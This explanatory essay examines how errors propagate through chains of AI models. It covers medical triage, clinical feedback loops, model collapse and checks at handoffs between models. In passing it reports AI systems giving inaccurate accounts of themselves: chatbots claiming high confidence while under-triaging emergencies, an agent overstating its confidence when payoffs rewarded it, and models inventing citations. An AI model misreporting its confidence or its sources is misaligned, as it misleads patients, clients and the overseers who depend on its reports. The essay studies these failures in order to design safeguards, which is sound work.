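Removing information can also make models more cautious. When Ramaswamy and colleagues left out the test results, ChatGPT Health became far more likely to over-triage patients who could have stayed at home. Under-triage of emergencies fell slightly, from 56.2% to 46.9%, but this could have been due to chance. Omissions are therefore most dangerous when the summary leaves out the one alarming fact and keeps the reassuring ones.

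A true but irrelevant detail can also cause harm. In one vignette about a young man with suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT Health showed a banner with a crisis line in all 16 responses when the message left out his laboratory results, but in none of 16 when it included normal results. Normal laboratory results don't indicate a lower risk of suicide. A summarising model that adds an accurate "all tests normal" to every note could therefore disable a safeguard further down the chain.

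According to Alexander, a team at UT Southwestern Medical Center used real records to pair patients who looked equally sick on arrival, only one of whom later got worse. The team then asked AI models which patient to see first. Over 221,556 tests, adding one stigmatising detail moved some of the high-risk patients down the queue. In a chain, an upstream model could copy such a detail from an old record into today's note, where it would influence the score even if it was irrelevant to today's symptoms. Ramaswamy and colleagues also cite earlier work in which distracting clinical details and disruptive patient behaviour lowered diagnostic accuracy by 21% on average.

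The hospital could try to catch these errors by asking the scoring model to rate its confidence and sending low-confidence cases to a nurse. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) suggests this wouldn't help much. The chatbots under-triaged 23 emergencies and reported high confidence every time. They also reported high confidence in 95.6% of all ratings, so the result is roughly what one would expect if confidence were unrelated to accuracy.

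### A worked example of a dropped warning sign

The following numbers are invented. Fifty patients with emergencies go through the hospital's chain, and each mentions a warning sign to the chatbot, such as chest pain that spreads to the jaw. The scoring model recognises 95% of emergencies when the note includes the sign and 40% when it doesn't.

If the summary always keeps the sign, the expected number of missed emergencies is 5% of 50, or 2.5. Now suppose that the summary drops the sign for 4% of the patients, which is two people. The expected number of misses becomes

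48 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.60 = 2.4 + 1.2 = 3.6.

Summaries that are right 96% of the time thus lead to 44% more missed emergencies. In general, the number of extra misses is N·d·(s₁ − s₀), where N is the number of emergencies, d is the share of notes that lose the sign, and s₁ and s₀ are the shares of emergencies that the scoring model identifies with and without the sign. To make up for the two bad notes, the scoring model would have to identify 97.3% of emergencies when the note includes the sign, instead of 95%.

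The calculation assumes that the summary drops signs at random. The summary may drop vague signs more often, such as "a funny feeling in my arm", which the scoring model might have missed anyway. If the model had only a 70% chance of recognising each of those two patients with the sign in the note, the dropped signs would add 0.6 misses instead of 1.1.

A typical hospital note has many facts that don't affect how urgently the patient needs care. A summary of the note could therefore score 99% on a test that counts preserved facts and still omit 4% of the warning signs, so the hospital would have to measure the warning signs separately.

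### Compared with nurses

In the worked example, the chain with the faulty summary still identifies 92.8% of emergencies. This rate should be judged against that of people, who make many mistakes in triage. In Wong and Wong's study, 130 patients turned out to have a serious course of illness. The nurses who first saw them had put 117 (90.0%) in a sufficiently urgent category, and the chain put 124 (95.4%) in one.

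The difference is seven patients at one hospital (p = 0.02), so it could easily be larger or smaller elsewhere. The chain also depended on notes that nurses had written after seeing the patients. A nurse who writes "pale and sweating" has already done part of the triage, and a chatbot that only reads typed messages could not have made that observation. The study therefore supports using a model to check a nurse's rating, as Wong and Wong propose, more than it supports replacing the nurse with a chatbot at the start of the chain.

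A nurse is also in the room with the patient and can ask about chest pain if the note doesn't mention it. The later models in the hospital's chain can't do this unless someone builds them a way to question the patient.

### Device rules and software that feeds software

In both the United States and the European Union, whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it to do. The US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software, but only if it advises health professionals, does not analyse medical images or signals, and lets the professionals review the basis of its advice so that they don't rely mainly on the software. An urgency score with its reasons attached might qualify if a nurse has time to read them. Software that reorders scans doesn't qualify, and neither does a chatbot that gives patients medical advice.

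This exemption is meant for output that a professional reads, so it fits poorly when a summary goes straight to a scoring model. But if the maker sells the summariser as a paperwork tool, regulators may not treat it as a medical device.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation comes closer to addressing the problem. It puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment decisions in class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could do, and requires an independent body to assess products in these classes. Software that drives a device or influences its use falls into the same class as the device. If the scoring model is a class IIb device, a summariser built to feed it arguably belongs in class IIb too. This is harder to argue for a general note-writing tool that the hospital itself chose to connect to the scoring model, even though the patient faces the same risk.

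Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that consumer health AI may need safety evaluation before release, much as medical devices do. For a chain of models, the evaluation would have to test the models together, because a scoring model that passed its test on nurses' notes could do worse on another model's summaries.

### Who bears the loss

Under-triage harms the patient first, and money can compensate for only part of that harm. Some patients have sued. In July 2026, CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reported on a lawsuit alleging that OpenAI practised medicine without a licence and failed to protect users who seek health advice. That case concerns a single chatbot. If several models were chained together, the patient might also have to find out whether the chatbot, the summary or the score was at fault, and each may come from a different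 company.

In medical triage, harm can appear within hours. Castanet's *Alberta emergency doctors detail waiting room horrors, preventable deaths to minister* describes a letter from emergency doctors listing six deaths and more than 30 near misses that a medical association collected over two weeks. The doctors blamed overcrowding, and the report doesn't mention AI, but the cases show how waiting can harm patients. One man with a fever and a rapid heartbeat left after almost eight hours. An ambulance brought him back hours later with a severe blood infection, and he died.

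The people who run the software may learn of the harm much later or not at all. If a chatbot tells someone to wait, that person may end up at a hospital where the staff don't know about the conversation. None of the four primary-care studies followed patients over time. Hospital staff could compare the first ESI level with what happened next, but a bad outcome doesn't prove the rating was wrong, since some patients deteriorate despite correct triage.

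The error is easy to correct until the patient deteriorates. A nurse who checks the waiting room can repeat the measurements and move someone up the queue in a minute or two. Running the scoring model again on the same summary would produce the same level, so the second check needs to include reassessing the patient. Once the patient has deteriorated, even the right treatment may not be enough. One woman described in the Alberta letter waited eight hours before doctors found that her bowel was obstructed. By then she had developed sepsis, and she died despite emergency surgery.

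## Errors that return through records, feedback and training data

Someone chose to connect the models in the chains described so far, but a shared record can connect models without anyone deciding to. A triage note stays in the patient's record long after the visit ends. If a summarising model leaves the patient's chest pain out of the note, another hospital's software may read the incomplete note a month later, and a company may train a new triage model on it a year later. The people who run the summariser may never hear of either use.

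### Readers nobody knows about

Software engineers described this problem before LLMs existed. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) uses the term "undeclared consumers" for systems that silently take a model's output as their input. For example, a model's predictions may be stored in a log or shared file, and an engineer with a deadline may use them because they are the most convenient data available.

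Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026) give a newer example in *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems*. A company builds a model that scores the mood of customers' messages so that support staff can sort them. A marketing team starts using the scores without telling the developers. When the developers change how the model divides text into tokens, the marketing team's software starts to misclassify messages, and its business reports change without warning.

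Sculley and colleagues also described "hidden feedback loops", in which two systems influence each other indirectly through the world. In their example, two investment firms use separate stock-prediction models, and a bug in one model changes what its firm buys, which can affect how the other model behaves. They distinguish this from a direct feedback loop, in which a model influences its own future training data. Tukur and colleagues use "hidden feedback loop" for something closer to the direct kind, such as a recommender that learns from clicks on its own suggestions. A team can look for a direct loop in its own data, but it has to know that another firm's model exists to find a loop that runs through it.

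### A warning that removes its own evidence

A feedback loop can produce a wrong estimate even when every model and staff member does a good job. Suppose 1,000 patients a year arrive at a hospital with a certain pattern of blood results, and 30% of them would go into septic shock without early treatment. A risk model learns this from old records and alerts staff whenever the risk is above 20%. Staff act on 80% of the alerts, and treatment prevents shock in half of the treated patients who would otherwise have developed it. That spares 120 patients, so 180 go into shock instead of 300.

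The hospital then trains a new model on that year's records, in which only 18% of these patients went into shock. The new model puts their risk at 18% and raises no alert. Staff stop treating them early, and 300 go into shock the following year. In general, if r is the risk without treatment, a the share of alerts that staff act on and e the share of cases that treatment prevents, the records show a risk of

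r(1 − ae).

The better the treatment works, the safer these patients look to the next model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls such a loop "self-negating".

The 18% figure is the correct risk for patients whose doctors still receive the old model's alerts. But *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) points out that doctors read a risk score as the risk under ordinary care without a model, which here is 30%. The new model could in principle account for the treatment if the records showed who received it because of an alert, but the same paper says that recording this is often impractical, particularly in most UK healthcare settings.

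Older records help for a while. If the hospital trains on one year from before the alerts and one year with them, the average is 24% and the alerts continue. But each further year with alerts adds another year at 18%, and the average falls below 20% once the data include six years with alerts.

The old model also starts to look worse than it is, since it predicted 30% and the records show 18%. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* demonstrates this with a published model for health records. In its simulation, doctors treated extra patients because of the model's warnings, and some bad outcomes became good ones. The model's measured accuracy fell as treatment became more frequent and more effective, although its predictions were as good as before. A hospital that thought the model had become less accurate might replace it even though it was saving lives.

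### The intensive-care simulation

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), estimated how large these effects could be. They used the records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. The researchers simulated the use of predictive models with these patients, varying how often clinicians followed a model's advice and how well the resulting treatment worked.

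The comparison fixed sensitivity at 90%, so each model had to identify 90% of the patients who had the bad outcome. Specificity is the share of patients without that outcome whom the model correctly does not flag, so lower specificity means more false alarms.

| Scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| A model predicts deaths, and the hospital retrains it once on records made during its use | It loses 9% to 39% of its specificity |
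| A model predicts kidney injury, and the hospital later trains a new model to predict deaths | The new model loses 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| The hospital uses both models at the same time | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

The second scenario most resembles an undeclared consumer. The team that builds the death model may know nothing about the kidney model, whose alerts have changed which patients survive. Patients with early signs of kidney trouble now do better in the records than they would have without those alerts.

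In the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, one of the researchers calls this "a model-eat-model world" in which a carelessly deployed model can eventually make itself useless. The simulation doesn't establish that a model would become useless. It retrained the death-prediction model only once, and the losses ranged from modest to severe depending on assumptions about clinicians and treatments. Vaid and colleagues acknowledge that hospitals rarely know these factors in advance. The simulation also covered only yes-or-no predictions from tables of data, so its percentages are weak evidence about LLMs that read notes.

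Retraining isn't harmful in itself. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* used emergency triage records to predict which patients a hospital would admit. A model trained on 2016 and 2017 data scored 0.875 on average over the next six years, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Retraining it every six months raised the score to 0.893. Retraining probably helped because this was a simulation on past records and nobody acted on the predictions, so the new data reflected changes in patients and practice but not the model's influence.

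### A national risk score in Scotland

Scotland's health service has had to deal with this problem in SPARRA, a score that estimates each resident's risk of an emergency hospital admission within 12 months. General practitioners (GPs) can see the scores and may offer closer follow-up to patients at high risk. Version 3 went into use in 2012–13. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) describes version 4, which was built from the records of about 4.8 million people between 2013 and 2018, when GPs could already see version 3.

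If a risk factor led GPs to intervene, and the intervention worked, version 4 may have learned that the factor is harmless. Patients with that factor would then get lower scores and perhaps less care. Liley and colleagues argue that this could happen but don't measure how often it does. They suggest showing GPs the higher of the two scores, which avoids the underestimates but slightly lowers accuracy.

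The loop may also affect the comparison between the versions. Each version listed the 50,000 people with the highest predicted risk, and about 4,000 more people were admitted from version 4's list than from version 3's. Liley and colleagues count this in favour of version 4, which is probably mostly right. But if GPs kept some people on version 3's list out of hospital, the comparison counts those people as version 3's errors.

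*The early warning paradox* (Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point with records from King's College Hospital in London. The usual ways of testing a new model can give paradoxical results there because the hospital already has a warning system. For example, a new model could score lower for flagging a patient whom staff had already rescued.

To learn the risk without alerts, a hospital has to observe similar patients whose doctors received none. That is difficult if it treats everyone above a fixed score, because no patients above that score go untreated. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, write that the hospital can pause the intervention temporarily or choose at random who receives it. Both options withhold possibly useful help from some patients. Chen and colleagues also developed a method that uses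 the treated patients' results, so that a randomised trial yields more information from the same number of people.

### Predictions that come true because of the model

Some feedback loops can hide a model's error because decisions based on its prediction bring about the predicted outcome. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example involving ECMO, in which a machine takes over the work of the lungs. A model gives a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance, so this patient doesn't get it and dies. After several years of such decisions, a retrained model puts the chance at 0%. Meanwhile, ECMO may have improved enough to save many of these patients, but the records can't show this because none of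 them received it.

The ECMO model appears more accurate as it does more harm, unlike the septic-shock model, which appeared less accurate the more it helped patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* proves that a model can harm a group of patients and still distinguish well, after deployment, between those who will do badly and those who won't. A hospital that monitors only accuracy could therefore keep the ECMO model and discard the one for septic shock.

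### Model collapse

In the clinical loops, the training data still records what happened to real patients, but an LLM trained on another LLM's text may have no such record. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that an editorial published with Vaid and colleagues' study made the comparison with LLMs, observing that they "collapse" when developers train them repeatedly on their own output.

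The standard reference is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, which Shumailov and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained the next model on its output, and repeated the process. The later models increasingly produced text to which the original model would have assigned a high probability, and they also introduced errors of their own. After several generations, a model responded to a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails.

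Rare cases disappear first because of random sampling, regardless of how LLMs work. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 notes and two of them describe a rare condition. A model learns that 0.2% of notes mention the condition and writes 1,000 new notes, each with a 0.2% chance of mentioning it. The new set contains two such notes on average, but it has about a 14% chance of containing none. In that case, neither the next model nor any model after it learns of the condition. The table gives the approximate chance that the condition has disappeared, if each model learns only from the previous model's notes.

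| Notes with the condition in the original 1,000 | After 1 generation | After 5 generations | After 10 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14% | 54% | 71% |
| 10 | less than 0.01% | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | practically 0% | practically 0% | practically 0% |

A test on typical notes would barely show the loss, because the common conditions all remain. The calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes that the models reproduce every condition at the right rate on average. A model that produces typical wording too often will lose the unusual notes sooner.

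But few developers would throw away all their original data. Even Shumailov and colleagues found only minor degradation when they kept a tenth of it in each round. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested two approaches, replacing the old data in each generation and adding the new data to the old. When they added the new data, the models' error stayed within a limit however many generations they ran.

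A simple case shows why. Suppose that each generation estimates an average from a fixed number of new data points, and that chance adds an error with variance v. If the new data replaces the old, the errors pile up and the variance after n generations is nv. If the new data joins the old, it makes up only 1/n of the total in generation n, so its error counts for 1/n as much and the variance is

v(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

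which never exceeds about 1.64v. The two original notes on the rare condition also stay in the collection for good.

This is a strong reply to the claim that AI-written text on the internet will inevitably ruin future models, but it is less reassuring when the errors all go in one direction. Suppose each model mentions a vague warning sign, such as "a funny feeling in my arm", only 90% as often as its training notes do. If each model's notes replace the previous training notes, the sign appears 35% as often after ten generations as it did originally. If the hospital instead keeps all the notes for training, the figure for the whole collection is 81% and still falling. Similarly, the older hospital records delayed the loss of the septic-shock alert but did not prevent it.

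To keep the original notes, the hospital also has to know which ones they are. If doctors use a model to draft notes and the record doesn't show this, nobody can later separate the doctors' observations from the model's wording.

### Invented sources in official reports

False output enters records that people trust. In May 2025, the White House's Make America Healthy Again Commission released a report that cited sources that don't exist. Haber, in *The Invisible Ripple Effect* (2026), infers from the pattern of the citations that generative AI likely made them up, but this is unconfirmed. The White House first blamed "formatting issues", then released a revised version.

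Haber cites a database that listed 979 court cases involving AI hallucinations by 1 March 2026, and reports that the journal *PLOS ONE* retracted an article with 18 references that nobody could verify. Haber also describes how the news site CNET used AI to write personal finance articles, some of which contained mathematical errors, and how its sister site Bankrate carried them too.

These cases are good evidence that a model's errors can enter lasting records. They don't show that a later model read the invented sources or learned from them, or that anyone received worse treatment as a result. Haber writes in the abstract that fabricated citations "propagate through brief banks and court opinions", but in the introduction only that fictional precedents "may infiltrate" legal databases. A court filing that becomes known for its invented cases may be relatively harmless, because the scandal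 warns later readers. The training of Claude 4 is better evidence for the next step, from stored output to a later model. According to Anthropic's system card, the training data included published transcripts of an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus responded to a deliberately fictional scenario, and an early version of Claude Opus 4 repeated details from it. The transcripts were not hallucinations by Claude 3 Opus, but the case shows that a later model can accidentally pick up an earlier one's stored output.

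### Why correcting the first model is not enough

Suppose the company behind the summarising model finds out that it omits chest pain and fixes the fault. New notes will include the symptom, but the old notes, and any copies in other hospitals' systems, will still lack it. What a triage model learned from those notes is spread across its parameters, so its developers can't correct the error by editing a single line. They would have to retrain the model on corrected notes, and they may be unable to correct the notes if the chest pain wasn't recorded anywhere else.

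The correction can also cause new errors. Sculley and colleagues warn that a model may have adapted to a fault in its input, so removing the fault can disrupt the model. For example, suppose a severity score reads two points too high for every patient, and a program that assigns hospital beds has learned that patients with a score of 7 need a bed, although their true severity is 5. If the company then corrects the score without telling anyone, patients with a true severity of 5 or 6 fall below the cutoff and don't get a bed, even though the bed program hasn't changed.

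The hospital could protect itself by using a frozen copy of the old score until someone has tested the new one. Sculley and colleagues recommend such copies but note that they go out of date. A frozen copy also keeps the known fault in use. The company could warn its users before the change, but if the bed program is an undeclared consumer, the company doesn't know that the hospital uses the score.

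## Checks that stop an error between models

If a triage note omits a patient's chest pain, the hospital can correct it most easily while the patient is still there to ask and no other system has read the note. A check at the handoff between models can catch the omission in time, but the right kind of check depends on why the next model would let the error through.

### Handoffs that carry the source

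If the next model lacks the source, the upstream model can send the relevant passage along with its answer. In the debt case, the extraction model could hand over a record like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Company | The manufacturer's legal name and registration number |
| Quantity | Net debt |
| Value | 12 |
| Unit | Million US dollars |
| Date | 31 December 2025 |
| Source | Annual report 2025, page 84, second table |
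| Passage | "Net debt (USD million): 120" |
| Status | Not checked |

The value is still wrong, but it now conflicts with the passage a few lines below. A program can open the report at page 84, confirm that the passage appears there word for word, read the number and unit from it, and compare them with the record. It would find 120 where the record has 12 and stop the handoff. The program has to check the passage against the report because a model can invent a passage as easily as a figure.

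Separate fields for the quantity and its unit help catch other mistakes. In Shen's example, the chain calculated trading volume instead of volatility. A field that accepts only a yearly percentage would reject that figure.

The record doesn't confirm that the model chose the right passage, so last year's debt figure could still get through. Sending the column headings too would help, as long as a check compares them with the date.

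A record also covers only what the model extracted, so it would not have revealed the risk disclosures missing from the notes in Liu and Liu's experiment. Designers can add required fields for facts they can list in advance. A triage note could have a chest pain field that accepts "yes", "no" or "not asked", to distinguish patients who denied having chest pain from those who were never asked. This works less well for a symptom nobody thought to list, such as a funny feeling in the arm.

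Bu and colleagues found that later models benefit from seeing the source passage. *What Do Agents Communicate?* reports that groups of agents do significantly worse when their messages leave out reasoning and verification. But an earlier model's reasoning can also contain its error, so if there isn't room for both the reasoning and the source passage, it is probably better to include the passage.

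### Passing on doubt

A tidy record can make a doubtful value look certain. Suppose the page is smudged, and the extraction model assigns 12 only a slightly higher probability than 120. The value field holds only one number, so the record is the same as it would be for a confident reading. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "confidence laundering" for cases where a later model treats the value as reliable because it arrives in a clean, valid form.

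The simplest remedy is to let the model abstain. If the format requires a number, the model has to supply one even when it can't read the page. Allowing "unreadable" as an answer lets a program send that page to a person.

Abstaining only helps if the model does it in the right cases, and models' reports of their own confidence are a poor guide to which cases those are. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tracked the confidence agents reported as they discussed a question. It rose by 5.5 points when the final answer was right and by 10.5 points when it was wrong, and discussions that reached a wrong answer ended at nearly 90% confidence. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), researchers told an LLM agent its true chance of success at each task, and it still reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks where that chance was low. This was a toy game in which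 reports could affect the agent's payoff, so it is better evidence about incentives than about honest mistakes in judging confidence.

The firm could instead run the extraction ten times. If seven runs return 120 and three return 12, the record can include both values with their counts. *LProp* (2026) argues that a confidence score alone lacks the alternatives a later model would need to revise a decision, although fuller descriptions make every later input longer and more expensive. Repetition won't reveal a consistent misreading, because if a confusing table leads the model to return 12 every time, the record will show ten matching answers.

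It is less clear whether the next model will act on the doubt. When Shi and colleagues passed on a signal of uncertainty, every downstream model they compared became less overconfident. But this could also happen if the models became more doubtful about everything. It would be more useful to know whether the signal made them doubt wrong values more than right ones.

The form of the warning seems to matter a good deal. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested agents that used facts stored in their memory to decide whether to grant requests for access. The agents gave less weight to a claim with hedged wording, although "reportedly" had little effect on most models, and they ignored a separate "unverified" tag. When instructed not to trust the memory, the agents referred even correct entries to someone else. These are constructed settings from a single researcher, but they suggest that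 the line "Status: Not checked" in the record above could have no effect on a model. It would be safer for a program to read that line and hold the record until it has been checked.

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) warns that agents may ignore confidence scores or respond to them badly. Training may help, and the paper uses reinforcement learning to teach agents both to report their confidence accurately and to use the scores. Accuracy matters because, according to *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, agents can do better by exchanging probabilities than by exchanging decisions, but this advantage can disappear when the probabilities are biased.

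Uncertainty also has to be passed on through more than one handoff. The calculating model can have full confidence that 12 divided by 60 is 0.2, but that confidence covers only the division, not the numbers it was given. *PropUQ-MAS* (2026) points out that the usual measures of uncertainty treat each output in isolation, so they can rate an answer as reliable when its input was contaminated. *Lost in Communication* calls the weakening of the uncertainty signal between two agents "vanishing uncertainty".

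A program can use simple arithmetic to include the uncertainty in earlier figures in its results. If the debt figure has a 70% chance of being right, the earnings figure has a 90% chance, and their errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that both are right. The program should then give the ratio calculated from them about a 63% chance of being right, even if the division is certain to be correct.

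Shi and colleagues would go further and pass on part of the upstream model's internal state. In their test with a very small model, Qwen-1.5B, the internal state predicted the model's uncertainty better than a score or a written explanation did. The method requires access to the upstream model's internals and a downstream model that can use them, which firms that rent commercial models usually don't have.

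### Checks that do not ask another model

The source and a measure of doubt don't help much if the checking model misreads the same table in the same way. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *COCO*, try to avoid this by monitoring agents with a model of a different architecture, and report an average improvement of 6.5%. That figure is for their whole system, which also returns a faulty agent to a saved state and tells it what went wrong. Models with different designs can still make the same mistakes, as Rao and Callison-Burch found with their decision models.

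A check is more independent when its answer comes from something other than a language model:

| Check | Error it can catch | Error it cannot catch |
|---|---|---|
| A program recomputes the ratio | The model divided wrongly | The debt figure was already wrong |
| A developer writes a test from the refund rule | The code refuses a refund on day 30 | The rule itself is wrong, or no test covers the case |
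| A fixed rule sends every patient with very low blood oxygen to a nurse | The scoring model rated such a patient as non-urgent | The patient is in danger for a reason that no rule covers |
| A program looks up the ticker in the exchange's own list | APLE appears in an order for Apple | The client meant a different company |

Recomputation is the easiest of these checks to overestimate. A program that divides the extracted net debt of 12 by 60 will get 0.2, and its agreement with the model may look like confirmation. To catch the missing digit, the program has to calculate net debt from other figures. If the report's balance sheet shows borrowings of $150 million and cash of $30 million, net debt should be $120 million. A model may still have to extract those two figures, but the check would miss the original error only if the model made a matching mistake in them.

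The clinical rule has the same weakness if it reads the oxygen level from another model's summary. Taking the value directly from the measuring device is safer. The hospital can also let the rule raise a patient's urgency but never lower it. A badly chosen threshold then wastes staff time but doesn't send an urgent patient to the back of the queue.

A database is a good check only if someone is responsible for its contents. A public package registry is not a good check because anyone can add to it. Even a well-kept database goes out of date, for example when a company changes its ticker.

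These checks only work for questions with a definite answer. No database can show whether a client should buy the manufacturer's shares. The firm can verify the figures behind the recommendation, but it must still rely on a model or a person to judge what follows from them.

### What a proof about a workflow covers

Engineers can sometimes prove that a workflow will behave as specified for every permitted input, which testing cannot do. Morris and colleagues design their workflow system, GraphFlow, around such proofs. Each verified step has a contract with a precondition, which must hold before the step runs, and a postcondition, which the step guarantees afterwards. Two steps fit together if the postcondition of the first implies the precondition of the second.

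In the debt case, the division step could require debt and earnings to be in the same unit, with earnings above zero, and guarantee that its result is debt divided by earnings. A proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs, could then confirm that the step never receives one amount in dollars and the other in euros. A workflow that connected the steps wrongly would fail this check before anyone used it.

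But $12 million is an amount in dollars, so it satisfies the contract. The designer could add the condition that the value equals the net debt in the report. Nobody can prove that a language model will always meet that condition, so the designer would have to assume it. Morris and colleagues put steps by AI models, people and outside systems in separate lanes of their diagrams, and treat the results of those steps as assumptions in their proofs. The software can record each result and check it against a contract at run time, which stops values that break the contract but lets plausible wrong ones through.

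The proof also doesn't catch errors in the specification. If someone mistakenly writes "fewer than 30 days" in the contract for the refund rule, the system can prove that the code refuses refunds on day 30, as specified. Morris and colleagues list such bad specifications among the ways their system can fail. The strongest guarantees don't cover workflows with loops, such as those that send rejected work back for another attempt.

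Their clinical pilot used a prototype without the verified part, so it doesn't test any of this. The pilot counted a run as complete once the software had created an order in the patient's electronic record, so its completion rate describes a single step. Most of the failures came from missing permissions and problems such as duplicate patient records. A proof about the diagram would not have prevented those, though a precondition might have caught some earlier.

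### Choosing where to check

Checking every handoff takes a lot of resources, so a designer needs to know which ones matter most. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) estimate this from how each agent responds to planted errors. They run the same question through the same agents twice, once normally and once with an error planted in what some or all of the agents read. Another LLM then compares the two runs and, for each of four kinds of error, scores how much each agent's input and output changed on a scale from 0 to 1.

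The method uses many such pairs to fit two sets of numbers for each agent. The first set describes how the agent's input changes when the source and earlier messages change, and the second describes how its output changes when its input changes. The method then multiplies these numbers along each path through the workflow that reaches the final answer and adds up the results.

With only one kind of error, the calculation is short. Suppose a planted error changes the calculating model's input by 0.8. If that model passes on 90% of a change and the recommending model passes on half, the predicted change in the recommendation is

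0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.36.

In a simple chain, halving either model's share would have the same effect on this error, so the calculation doesn't help decide where to put a check. It is more useful when the workflow branches, because an agent whose output reaches the answer by several paths can affect it more than you would expect from the agent's own score.

Yu and colleagues tested how well the method ranked combinations of workflow, error and location by how strongly the final output responded. The average rank correlation between predicted and measured responses was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. Direct regression, which uses the planted change to predict the final one without using information about the agents in between, achieved 0.47.

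The method predicted the size of the response much less well. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for direct regression. A designer could use it to decide which part of a workflow to protect first, but the predicted value of 0.36 isn't reliable. The scores measure changes in content after a planted error, so 0.36 doesn't mean a 36% chance of a wrong recommendation.

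The researchers also used the estimates to choose one agent to receive retrieved evidence. Compared with no retrieval, this raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points and used 16% more tokens. Giving the evidence to the agents at the start of the workflow used more tokens and was less accurate on all three models. Targeted retrieval used only 55% to 60% as many tokens as giving the evidence to every agent. It was 4 points more accurate than that option on the largest model, 2 points less accurate on the smallest, and less accurate by a wider margin on the third.

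These runs had no planted errors, so the 19-point gain measures how much the evidence improved ordinary answers, not how many errors it stopped from spreading. The comparison also didn't test giving the evidence to one randomly chosen agent, so any sensible choice of agent might have produced some of the gain.

In a separate repair experiment, the researchers disabled some agents by telling them to return only a placeholder, then let each selection method, including random choice, restore one agent. Accuracy was about 17% with the faults, 31% after the researchers' own method chose which agent to restore, and 32% when all the agents worked. The other methods did worse. However, returning only a placeholder is an unusually obvious fault.

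In the same study, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points on average, depending on the model, when an error reached every agent through the shared input, but by about 2 to 4 points when the same error reached only one agent. For someone who can't run all these measurements, a document or record that several models read is probably the first thing to check.

These results come from three Qwen models, six fixed workflows and ten sets of questions about general knowledge and reasoning. None of the tasks involved valuing a company, writing code or triaging patients. In the prediction tests, the LLM that scored the changes also received information about the planted error. It was told not to use this information as evidence, but the information may still have influenced its scores.

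### When a person is the gate

A person can notice things that no rule covers, but has only so many hours. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, treat AI-assisted work as a queue for human attention. If drafts arrive at random at a rate of λ per hour, and reviewers can supply C hours of attention per hour, the average wait before someone starts on a draft is

λq / (2C(C − λm)),

where m is the average attention that a draft needs and q is the average of the square of that time. The bottom of the fraction approaches zero as λm approaches C, so waits grow very quickly when reviewers are almost fully occupied. Because q uses squares, a few very long jobs lengthen the wait much more than many slightly slow ones.

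In the main example, one reviewer works on the queue (C = 1) and spends half an hour on each AI draft. In 15% of cases, an error escapes and comes back later, needing about two hours and twenty minutes of repairs. Review and repairs together average 0.85 hours per draft, compared with one hour for doing the whole job by hand. The table applies the formula to these numbers, with q at about 1.63.

| Drafts arriving per hour | Share of the reviewer's time they need | Average wait |
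|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 43% | 42 minutes |
| 0.8 | 68% | 2 hours |
| 1.0 | 85% | 5.4 hours |
| 1.1 | 94% | 13.8 hours |
| 1.2 | 102% | Grows without limit |

If the investment firm doubles its output from 0.5 to 1 draft an hour because the models write faster, the reviewer still has 15% of the day free, but each draft waits more than seven times as long for review. At 1.2 drafts an hour, drafts arrive faster than the reviewer can check them, so the backlog keeps growing.

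AI drafts can lengthen the wait even if output doesn't rise. At 0.5 jobs an hour, jobs done entirely by hand would wait only 33 minutes, because the time they take varies much less. Above about 0.76 jobs an hour, AI-drafted jobs wait less, because saving time matters more when the reviewer is busy. AI can relieve an overloaded team only if review and later repairs together take less human time than doing the job by hand, however fast the first draft is.

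Busy reviewers also have a reason to check less. In the model, a reviewer glances at each draft, estimates its chance of containing an error, and examines it closely only if that chance is above

θ / (κK),

where θ is the cost of delaying everyone else by using an hour on this draft, K is the loss if an error escapes, and κ measures how quickly review finds errors. Congestion raises θ. In one illustration, Bartolucci and Vivo make risky drafts more common, and the threshold rises from about 11% to 33%. The reviewer would then wave through a draft with a 30% chance of error, at a time when such drafts have become more frequent.

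This is a calculation about a rational reviewer, not an observation of real ones. But it is consistent with the developer study by He and colleagues, in which people reviewed a smaller share of changes as the number of changes grew. The model also assumes that the reviewer counts the full loss from an escaped error. If clients bear most of that loss, the reviewer may use too small a K and check even less. The queue will also look shorter than it should, because the repairs happen somewhere else.

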